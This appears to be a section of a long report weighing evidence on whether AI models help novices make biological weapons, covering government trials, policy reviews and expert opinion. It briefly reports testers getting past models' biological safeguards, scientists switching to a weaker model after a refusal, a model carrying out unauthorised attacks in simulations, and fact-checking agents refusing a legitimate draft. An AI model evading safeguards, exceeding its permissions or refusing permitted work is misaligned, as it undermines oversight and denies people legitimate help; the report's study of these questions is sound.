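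An outside audit would help with both secrecy and shifting standards. Walsh warned in 2024 that people would perceive a conflict of interest in any study that a company funded itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can now demand an external review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reported that the trust had not used this power.

Even an auditor with full access to the trials would find it hard to infer the level of risk from a score. Anthropic acknowledged in its Opus 4.6 system card, quoted by Transformer, that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it could not see restricted information about them.

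## Assessments by government bodies

Two government bodies, a US weapons laboratory and Britain's AI institute, have published results from tests with novices. Their findings are at least as worrying as those of the most similar safety-funded studies. If safety donors were the reason for alarming findings about AI and biology, the government findings should be less worrying. However, the American test was very small, and the British results came with very little data.

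### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small laboratory trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). It randomly split ten employees with no wet-lab experience into two groups of five. One group could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other only the internet. Each person had about three days to get laboratory bacteria to make proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Anyone who failed could try again.

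| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every line, but on the last line it led by only one person. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one additional person in the internet-only group succeeded on the second attempt, but their table shows two, which fits the total of three they report.

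With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more successes would be statistically significant. If o1 tripled the chance of finishing, from 20% to 60%, a trial this small would detect the improvement about one time in seven. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the trial a pilot and acknowledge that it was underpowered. They describe the results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

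Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt. The trial therefore compared AI plus some expert help with the internet plus some expert help. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't report how much help each group received, so readers can't tell whether the help narrowed or widened the gap between the groups.

The task may also have been too easy. Most people without AI eventually finished, which left little room for AI to make a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Since such tasks are hard to find, they suggest adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples that people without AI might struggle to diagnose.

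Making the task harder is sensible, but choosing obstacles because AI can overcome them would bias the test toward finding uplift. The proposal came from government scientists with no known funding from safety philanthropy, who were trying to solve an ordinary technical problem. If a Coefficient Giving grantee had proposed it, critics could have cited it as proof that donors pay for studies designed to find danger.

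They also argue that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should concentrate on how people use the models. Some of their observations are useful. Early volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Counting successes would have missed both problems. But someone who expects uplift can find signs of it in almost any collection of anecdotes, and dropping the statistical comparison would remove the main protection against that.

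*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, shows how easily a reader can pick the more striking number. It accepts that the pilot was too small for firm conclusions but calls the direction of the result suggestive, citing the first-attempt figures of three against one. The figures for confirmed products, three against two, would have looked much less suggestive. The blogger was assembling a team to do similar research, and so had a reason unrelated to safety donors to find the subject promising.

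The government funded the pilot through the laboratory's internal research fund, but the study had some ties to industry. OpenAI supplied access to ChatGPT, and Romero-Severson and colleagues thank two OpenAI employees for technical help. One of them, Tejal Patwardhan, had worked on the company's GPT-4 trial.

This government pilot favoured AI, while Active Site's much larger trial, which received money from safety philanthropy, did not. The contrast is the reverse of what the capture hypothesis predicts, but it deserves hardly any weight because one or two different outcomes at Los Alamos would have erased the gap.

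### A large British effect with little detail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has much more evidence. It has tested over 30 advanced models and published an overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

Its most informative biological result is that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, and even the low end is a substantial benefit.

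AISI did not publish either group's success rate, so outside readers cannot tell how many more people succeeded with AI. If 10% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible plan, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the AI group did. If 40% of the internet-only group succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be about 76%. This difference matters for estimating how many people could become dangerous.

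AISI also did not report the number of participants. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need at least about 260 plans to produce a confidence interval as narrow as the one AISI reported. Unless each participant wrote several plans, the study was probably larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, which had 100 participants.

It is also unclear how the non-experts' work was scored. In its tests of models working alone, AISI uses other AI models to mark plans on a ten-point scale, and it has checked a selection of plans in a laboratory. If AI graders also marked the non-experts' work, they may have been too generous to text that another AI had helped write. Esvelt's mirror bacteria study has the same weakness. AISI says it is still working out how to validate its automated graders.

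The most similar safety-funded study, by SecureBio and Scale AI, did not find the benefit that the government found. Novices who used AI to plan the construction of a virus did no better than those without it, perhaps because everyone had the key scientific paper. Safety funding therefore can't explain why the government's result was more alarming.

Models also scored high in AISI's tests without human users. AISI reported that the best systems were almost 90% better, in relative terms, than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The biology experts scored 44%, so the best models scored a little over 80%. On general biology questions, experts scored 38% and the best models about 60%. Like the scores on SecureBio's virology test, these scores don't measure uplift.

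AISI also reported that the models could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. In Active Site's trial, Rodriguez and colleagues later found a similar weakness. AISI stressed that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support a PhD-level researcher can give.

The report's claim about wet-lab work is the hardest to assess. AISI wrote that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and did not report how people without AI performed. The first statement would also be true of Active Site's trial, in which four novices with AI completed all the core tasks, but so did five without it.

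The link between AI use and success is also ambiguous. The model may have helped people succeed, but people who get further in an experiment also have more to ask about, and hard-working participants might both ask more questions and do better work. Randomly assigning people to use AI or not would remove this problem. AISI may well have done that, but readers can't tell from the report.

AISI said it hoped to release more of these laboratory results, but by late November 2026 its blog listed no such release. Its two chemical and biological posts of the year, both from October 26, covered specialised AI tools for biology rather than novices. In one, researchers found that removing dangerous data before training an open protein model worked well as a safeguard, but that later retraining could undo it.

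The other introduced *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can rebuild biological AI tools whose makers have published only limited details. Without internet access, the agents reproduced some functions well, but none clearly rebuilt the most complex tools. The researchers found moderate evidence that agents had memorised some of the material, but couldn't say how much this had helped. The finding matters for developers who keep a tool private to prevent misuse, but it doesn't change the results on novices.

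AISI has been more open about computer security than about biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that AISI commissioned. Biology may need more secrecy, but a success rate for the internet-only group would not help an attacker.

### One finding, two headlines

The Trends Report is a good test of interpretation because people with different interests described it. The safety-funded news site Transformer covered it in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which said AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible plan. That mistakes odds for probability, and would be roughly right only if very few people succeeded without AI. Readers could make the same mistake with Scale AI and SecureBio's "4.16× more accurate".

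Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory. AISI had checked some AI-generated plans there, which is different from watching novices carry them out. Critics of safety philanthropy would expect this exaggeration from a site it supports. But other journalists make the same mistake with odds ratios in stories about diet and medicine, and the underlying result came from a government.

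The government's own publicity leaned the other way. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, emphasised that safeguards were improving and spoke of "huge strides", though it also mentioned that testers had found a way past every system's safeguards. Its accompanying *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented the work as a way to cut through hype and misinformation.

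Both accounts had a basis in the evidence. In one pair of tests, AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. A minister who wants public confidence in AI would naturally mention that comparison first, while a journalist who covers AI risk would mention the novices.

### Three answers to one executive order

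Governments have also published reviews of other people's evidence. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Senator Cruz suspected RAND of helping to draft, led to three. The Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Commerce Department published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that July. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025 under a contract with the Department of Defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, had a much broader scope.

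| Review | Question | Evidence | Conclusion about biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, 2024 | How could AI help people make these weapons, or help to stop them? | Consultations with officials, companies, academics and outside evaluators | AI could lower barriers for attackers at every level of skill |
| Commerce, 2024 | Should the government restrict open models? | Public comments and published studies | Too little evidence to justify restrictions now, or to rule them out later |
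| National Academies, 2025 | How could AI tools for biology raise or reduce biological risk? | Published science and expert judgement | The tools could help design toxins but could not design a new virus |
| International report, 2026 | What can general-purpose AI do, and what risks does it bring? | Published research, company documents and government tests | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, but the effect on real-world risk is uncertain |

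None of the four assessments included a new uplift trial. They are evidence of how informed people interpreted the research. Counting them as four more findings would repeat the mistake 1a3orn noticed in 2023, when several documents cited the same class exercise.

The three American reviews suggest that a group can influence which topics the government studies without influencing its conclusions. Even if safety-funded advisers helped get biological risk into the executive order, the agencies that carried it out emphasized different things. The Commerce Department assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Seger and colleagues, Esvelt's group and other Open Philanthropy grantees had spent the previous year warning about open models, yet the department recommended monitoring them and collecting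 better evidence, a conclusion that was particularly unhelpful to the groups that wanted limits.

However, safety donors had backed some of the research available to the department. RAND's exercise and OpenAI's GPT-4 trial were the main published experiments with control groups, and both had reported null results six months earlier. So research backed by safety donors may have contributed to a government decision that many safety advocates disliked.

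Homeland Security reached the most worrying conclusion, and its evidence is the hardest to check. Its staff consulted specialists, some of whom presumably had access to restricted information, but the public can see only the judgement. The department described what AI "could" do without estimating how much it had already lowered any barrier, so almost no trial result would contradict its conclusion.

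The National Academies' review dealt mainly with specialised AI tools that learn from biological data, so it has little bearing on whether a chatbot can help a beginner in a laboratory, although it is often cited as reassurance about AI and bioweapons. The review also described the design of any new virus as beyond existing tools, but soon afterwards, in September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. This was a limited exception, because such viruses are harmless to people and much simpler than those that cause pandemics.

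### Thirty countries and the same few trials

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the most impressive credentials of the four. According to a summary of the same name by BISI, a British think tank, the report ran to 220 pages with 1,451 references and had more than 100 expert authors. Over 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel.

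An earlier instalment, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), says that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no particular policy. The panel's approval therefore does not mean that 30 governments agreed on how dangerous AI is in biology.

The report's 1,451 references do not provide much more evidence on this question, because only a handful of controlled studies existed when it came out on February 3, 2026. Active Site's trial and the study by SecureBio and Scale AI appeared later that month, too late to be included. The report gave considerable weight to the safeguards that several companies had added in 2025, although those were precautions rather than measurements of uplift.

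AISI also published the international report, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. A policymaker who cites the report and AISI's own work as separate confirmation may be counting some of the same evidence, and the same institution, twice.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI for years. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit whose early donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. The report is therefore tied to safety philanthropy through its chair, even though a government published it.

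But Bengio wrote it with contributors who held a range of views. They included Elizabeth Seger, who led the GovAI paper on open models, and Anson Ho, who criticised the AI companies' biological tests. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who also contributed, had both argued in 2024 that research on open models often failed to show any added risk over existing technology. Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of predictions about superintelligence, was among the senior advisers. A group like this is less likely to accept a one-sided reading of the evidence, but it may settle disagreements with cautious wording that everyone can accept. A finding of "uncertain" may therefore reflect either weak evidence or a compromise between people who are each confident in different conclusions.

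### The White House and biosecurity

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, warned in its biosecurity section that AI could give malicious people new ways to make dangerous pathogens. The people who wrote the plan had no wish to please safety donors, and David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed its introduction, is a well-known critic of those donors.

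The plan proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It recommended enforcement instead of voluntary promises, and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. It also proposed that the Commerce Department's AI centre test advanced models for national security risks, including biological weapons.

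Screening was one of the main recommendations of Soice and colleagues in 2023. But the administration disagreed with Open Philanthropy's grantees about open models and encouraged companies to release them. If a common donor had been the only reason to worry about AI and biology, the donor's political opponents could easily have dropped the subject.

The plan is weak evidence that the danger is real, because it contains no measurements. The idea could also have come from companies or safety-funded researchers, who had been briefing officials in Washington for two years.

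DNA screening also suited the administration because it puts most of the burden on DNA suppliers and their customers, while a rule against releasing powerful models would have burdened AI developers. A government that wanted faster AI development could accept the warning about biological risk without slowing that development much. Officials can agree with safety-funded researchers about a threat and still choose policies that reflect their own priorities.

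### How independent the testers are

A government-funded body can still have ties to outside groups. AISI built ReproBAIT "in collaboration with" SecureBio, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). SecureBio is a large Open Philanthropy grantee with firm views on AI bio uplift. The article on tacit knowledge by Jia and colleagues came out two days after AISI announced ReproBAIT.

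SecureBio also tries to influence officials directly, as most policy groups do. Its *2025 in Review* says that it briefed senior decision-makers and helped make its virology test the leading reference point for discussions of AI and biological risk. If officials learn what to measure from SecureBio, a government test may be based on SecureBio's assumptions even if SecureBio did not fund it.

Yet ReproBAIT's result does not look like a partner's attempt to exaggerate the risk, because the abstract reports the functions that the agents reproduced but also says that no agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tools. Nor does any public evidence show that the institute's larger finding about non-experts came from SecureBio.

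The government has also funded safety-linked groups. AISI paid RAND for the computer security trial and funded Epoch AI to interview researchers about automated AI research. Staff also have similar backgrounds. Jade Leung, whom AISI appointed chief technology officer in 2024, had worked at GovAI and OpenAI, and its chief scientist at the time, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These careers are unsurprising in a small field, but they make it plausible that AISI and safety-funded researchers ask similar questions because they share beliefs.

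AISI depends on companies for access to their models, which could discourage harsh findings. It has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trends Report did not compare named models or developers, which spared the companies embarrassment and prevented outsiders from matching the biological results to particular systems. But in September 2026, AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This makes it unlikely that AISI suppresses bad news to protect its access.

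AI companies are about to play a larger part in supporting British biosecurity. In October 2026 the government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the companies will contribute computing power, credits for using models, access and technical support. The government also wants philanthropic funding for the lab.

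The lab will be an independent nonprofit, and its first projects concern early detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It isn't meant to replace AISI's tests, and it can't have affected existing findings. If it later measures bio uplift, calling its results "government research" would be misleading, because up to two-thirds of its announced support will have come from companies whose models it might have to judge.

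### Why governments might exaggerate

Security agencies have reasons to stress threats even when no donor or company is involved. The Homeland Security office that wrote the 2024 report exists to counter weapons of mass destruction, so its staff are unlikely to conclude that a new technology requires no work from them. Officials also expect more blame for missing an attack than for warning about one that never comes. The British government gave AISI a more explicit security role in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

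These incentives have not always led to exaggeration. Western agencies underestimated the huge Soviet biological weapons programme and grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 2002, however, US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme with mobile production plants, which turned out to be false. Access to secret information can help agencies correct mistaken public views, but it can also shield their own mistakes from criticism.

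Other parts of government have the opposite incentive. The British ministers who publicise AISI's work also want AI to bring investment and growth, and the Trump administration saw regulation as a threat to American leadership. An official finding of high uplift might therefore please a security agency and annoy an economics ministry. As with company interests, someone could use these incentives to explain any result after seeing it.

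AISI shares its biological findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, which can act on them. These recipients may have the unpublished success rates and know how AISI graded the plans. Other readers must judge the strongest government evidence of bio uplift from one odds ratio and a sentence about novices in a laboratory.

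## Biosecurity experts without safety-philanthropy money

If safety donors are the reason people worry about AI and bioweapons, specialists funded by other sources should worry less. Testing this requires identifying those specialists. For academics, it makes more sense to count grants to the person's own centre or project than every grant to their university. Safety donors fund centres at many large universities, so counting every grant would rule out almost everyone there, and a grant to a computer science centre is a poor guide to what a historian at the same university thinks. Even with the narrower count, essays and interviews rarely carry funding statements, so "no known tie" is often the most that anyone can establish.

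### Lessons from the old weapons programmes

The best-known sceptics study how states and terrorists have tried to make biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the old American and Soviet programmes. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* attacks the idea that each new technology lets less skilled people make these weapons. People have made this prediction since the 1980s, about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and now make it about AI.

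Her main evidence comes from the Soviet bioweapons program. A Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent detailed protocols and samples to other facilities, but the staff there could not produce the weapons until people from the institute came to work beside them. The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years to succeed. After the visitors had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the protocol to local equipment and conditions still took much of that time.

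She gave more examples in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute, Vector, with leading virologists. Experienced weapons scientists trained them, but they still needed about five years to learn weapons work. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades because they started with no such expertise.

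Bad organisation made things worse. Leaders of a secret programme keep their staff apart to avoid detection, so a scientist with a problem may never meet the colleague who could solve it. They also tend to promote loyal people over competent ones, and South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Nobody in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had expertise in the biological agents it had chosen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also points to Libya and Iraq, which bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and left them in their crates because nobody knew how to use them.

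Sceptics disagree about how much of a barrier materials are. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the main barrier is knowledge, because would-be attackers can buy most biological equipment, since hospitals and companies use it too. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, expected a lack of reagents, equipment and tacit knowledge to hold back most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology. But it also called one possible misuse of AI protein-design tools "a real and potentially serious risk".

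### Whether tacit knowledge can be put into words

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's stories comes from physics. Western scientists long doubted Soviet measurements of sapphire quality because they could not reproduce them. After the Cold War, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick of greasing a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists still needed about a year to get equally good results.

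The story supports both sides of the debate over AI uplift. The trick can be described in one sentence, so a chatbot with that information could pass it on. But people who had heard the sentence and watched an expert do the trick still needed a year of practice.

Brent and McKelvey take the first side. Their RAND paper called for an end to relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities, and an AI model might be able to give guidance on each one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks definitions like this leave out the hard part. She distinguishes personal skills, which people may not know they have, from knowledge a team shares and loses when it splits up, and from an organisation's working habits. In her view, a chatbot offers only more written instructions, and a beginner cannot tell which of them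 are wrong.

Active Site's trial doesn't fully support either side. Most of its internet-only novices managed cell culture within eight weeks, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people usually need several months to a year beside an experienced colleague to learn such skills. The trial gives more support to her point about beginners, since many of the AI users went ahead with unworkable cloning plans. It could not test her argument that combining the stages is harder than doing each one, because its tasks did not connect.

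The historical evidence covers only a handful of programmes, nearly all from before cheap DNA synthesis. The superpowers wanted large, dependable stockpiles, whereas Righetti's risk model concerns a small group starting an epidemic, who would need to produce much less. The smallpox case partly answers this objection, because smallpox is contagious and its producers still needed the designers' help, but they too were producing for a military programme.

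The interviews may also have led people to see bioweapons as harder to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then had him describe every stage, and he changed his mind. American veterans also changed their minds this way. Their later answers are probably better informed, but almost any task seems harder once someone has listed everything that could go wrong.

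### What the sceptics say about AI

In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that she could not rule out the use of AI in a biological weapon, and complained that people jump from no danger to total danger with each new technology. She wanted analysts to ask whether AI would help by half a percent or by 10%, and accepted that 10% would be a lot. She said she would worry about a technology that made living agents behave more predictably outside the laboratory. She doubted that a machine could learn to recognise healthy cells by sight, as experienced biologists do. Researchers could now test this, because leading models accept photographs.

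In her article, she recommends studying how scientists actually use AI before regulating it. She would rather governments strengthened export controls and added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, who has written with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley since at least 2010, says in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI "can be a concern for bioweapons development but that possibility remains distant". She offers no data for this, and most of her article is about using AI to detect weapons programmes. Her scepticism predates the article, and she has good reason to distrust official alarm because she has closely studied a case where it was wrong. According to her CV, she worked at the State Department in 2003 on former Soviet weapons facilities, and in 2008 she published a paper on the false claim that Iraq had mobile bioweapons laboratories.

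Filippa Lentzos of King's College London has also cautioned against underrating tacit knowledge, but her best-known statement about AI is a warning about its misuse. She co-wrote a 2022 paper about an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. The model proposed 40,000 in six hours, a figure that MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still put in its headline. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for drug companies.

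Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was unimpressed by the same experiment. She said that nobody had made the molecules or shown that anyone could, and that promising drugs often fail late in development. She and Lentzos agree that weapons are hard to make, but they drew different lessons from the result. The experiment involved chemicals and a specialised tool, so Lentzos's response to it is weak evidence of what she thinks about chatbots and novices.

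### A reassuring review with company ties

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the sceptical case from published experiments. They examined the fears that language models help people gather information and plan an attack, and that specialised AI tools help them design something harmful. They found the research on both speculative and often poorly documented, and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. They argued that gathering information is only an early step, and that nobody had shown that doing it better makes a successful attack more likely. They called for research on the whole chain from a malicious idea to a release.

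Peppin and colleagues took their evidence on chatbots from four studies: the MIT class exercise, RAND's planning exercise, OpenAI's GPT-4 trial and a short statement by Anthropic that Claude 3 gave "minor uplift". Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of them. Peppin and colleagues wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. But RAND's teams with AI scored slightly lower than those without it, and Peppin and colleagues' table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

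Peppin and colleagues also treated the null results from the RAND and OpenAI studies as evidence that chatbots do not meaningfully raise the risk, although those studies could easily have missed a moderate effect. 1a3orn had criticised safety-funded researchers for basing a warning on thin evidence, and the evidence for this reassurance was only somewhat better. Peppin and colleagues did add that dismissing the danger altogether would be irresponsible.

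One estimate they cited can be read as either reassurance or a warning. It holds that only 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to make a harmful agent, and they cited it as a sign that the barriers are high. One source for it was Esvelt's testimony to the US Senate, which warned about how many people could cause a pandemic.

Three of the review's 13 authors, including Peppin, worked for Cohere, which sells language models, and one of them, Nick Frosst, co-founded it. A fourth worked for Mistral, a French competitor. Both companies have released open models. The review recommended directing attention towards models built for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", which would suit companies that sell general-purpose ones, though the advice may still be good. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) also concentrated on specialised models in *Dual-use capabilities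 of concern of biological AI models*, and several of them worked at a centre with safety funding.

The other nine authors worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The acknowledgements name no funder, but they thank Markus Anderljung and Richard Moulange for comments. Both had co-written the GovAI paper on open models that 1a3orn attacked, so people from the worried side had a chance to object before publication. Moulange remained worried. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, he discussed the evidence under the heading "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". One result he cited there concerned specialised design tools, which does not show that novices have become better at hands-on lab work.

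The review's evidence changed more than its conclusion between the two versions. The first quoted OpenAI's judgement that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. In the second, published in June 2025, Peppin and colleagues reported instead that a newer OpenAI system could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, and that Claude 3.7 was starting to match or exceed people on several biology tests. They mentioned SecureBio's virology test as a promising method but left out that the best model had outscored nearly all the experts. They still concluded that current models posed no immediate risk.

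*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the review used reassuring findings from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies revised their assessments within months. The revisions are a good reason not to cite the review as a description of 2026 models, but they don't show that it misjudged the models of 2024.

### From test scores to danger

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, many of them at a US government contractor. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) asks what biological tests of AI measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The late-August preprint grew out of notes for new members of his laboratory and draws on hundreds of papers.

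Several steps separate a model's test score from actual harm. The model has to know the answer, a person has to get it out of the model and recognise it as right, and then the person has to make it work in the lab. The person also has to intend harm and avoid getting caught. SecureBio's virology test measures the first step. Active Site's trial covered the first three, but with harmless materials and student volunteers.

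Turner's scepticism is qualified. In a February post, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), he described the past year as "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research". In his announcement of the preprint, he praises the field warmly and lists SecureBio, Active Site and Sentinel Bio among the groups whose work he used, but names no funder. He is building a research programme on AI and biosecurity, so, like most researchers, he has an interest in concluding that much work remains.

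Safeguards also caused Turner a minor problem while he was writing the preprint. He asked a group of AI agents to check the draft's facts, but nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, so he had to do the checking himself.

### The experts who are worried

In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, including work on dangerous viruses and toxins. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that no American law had required the company to look for such requests or disclose them. In one case, after Claude refused, the scientists turned to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Gounder publishes in a newsletter paid for by her readers and has no known tie to safety donors.

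She also quoted Tom Inglesby, a physician who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. He praised Anthropic for catching the attempts but called it "more serious bad news" that the government does not require tests for such dangers. Open Philanthropy has given his centre tens of millions of dollars since 2017, so he cannot count as independent, though journalists often present him simply as a public health expert. Michael Montague, who played down AI's part in biological risk, worked at the same centre.

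The five cases are weak evidence of bio uplift because the users were working scientists and nobody knows how they would have done without Claude. Anthropic itself wrote that it did not regard the cases as evidence of imminent threats. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He said that scientists who hide their location to reach a blocked model may be keeping a secret or may just want the best tools for their careers. Gounder printed his view alongside her own concerns.

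*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had surveyed over 100 national security specialists. About 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who think AI already raises the risk with people who only expect it to. Many national security experts have also never worked in a laboratory.

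Bettelheim and Owens also cite a warning by researchers from Fordham, Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia and New York University. Three of those six universities are also affiliations on the 2025 paper by Pannu and colleagues, which Inglesby co-wrote, so the six may not represent independent research networks.

In a short article, David Heslop and Joel Keep defended President Biden's executive order on AI as the best guide to how AI would affect the spread of chemical and biological threats. Heslop teaches population health at an Australian university and has no known tie to safety donors. Keep was a doctoral student there but also a fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, so his university affiliation alone doesn't show where his support came from.

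In its summary of the subject that September, MIT Technology Review reported that quite a few scientists considered existing safeguards sufficient. Virologists are harder to classify as worried or unworried. Those in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

### Money, discipline and the question people answer

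| Expert | Background | Known ties | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | History of weapons programmes | No known safety funding | People exaggerate what AI can do for attackers |
| Vogel | Science and intelligence studies | Former State Department posts | The danger is possible but distant |
| Peppin and colleagues | Mainly computer science | Cohere and Mistral | No immediate risk from the models they reviewed |
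| Turner | Data science and biodefence | Former government contractor | AI has changed a lot, but tests are far from measuring risk |
| Koblentz | Biodefence policy | No known safety funding | The reported cases prove little |
| Gounder | Medicine and public health | Reader-funded newsletter | The lack of legal safeguards is alarming |
| Inglesby | Medicine and public health | Centre funded by Open Philanthropy | The government should require tests |
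| Sundaram | Governance of biology | Centre co-founded by Jaan Tallinn | Tacit knowledge matters, but automation may erode it |

Lalitha Sundaram, in the last row, is a useful exception because she works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which owes its existence partly to a major safety donor. In *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, she nonetheless warns against treating AI as almost magical and doubts that a chatbot's instructions would be enough to make a weapon. She also raises a strong question for the historians, which is whether AI-assisted training and automated laboratories might weaken the barrier to making one.

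In this small group, people without known safety funding tend to be sceptical, while people with it disagree among themselves. The table includes only people who have spoken publicly, so it cannot show what biosecurity experts in general think. It also overstates the number of independent opinions, since Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have worked together for years.

Discipline seems to explain these experts' conclusions better than funding does. Scholars of weapons programmes have spent their careers studying why well-funded experts failed, and they expect beginners to fail too. Physicians and security officials are used to preparing for rare disasters, and they notice that nobody is in charge of preventing an AI-assisted biological attack. Views can also differ within one university. George Mason University's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*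 (2025) predicts that AI will soon lower the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, at the same university, disputes.

Much of the disagreement also arises because the experts are answering different questions. The sceptics mostly ask whether a chatbot could turn a beginner into a weapon-maker, while Gounder and Inglesby mostly ask what trained scientists might do with AI and whether any law would stop them. So someone could accept Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history in full and still want the government to test powerful models.

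Sceptics have incentives too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley published a book on the barriers to bioweapons in 2014, and a finding that chatbots had removed those barriers would damage an argument she has made for years. She has applied that argument to one technology after another and reached similar conclusions. 1a3orn accused safety-funded researchers of having conclusions that no evidence could change. A critic could say the same of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, although she has been right so far about the earlier technologies.

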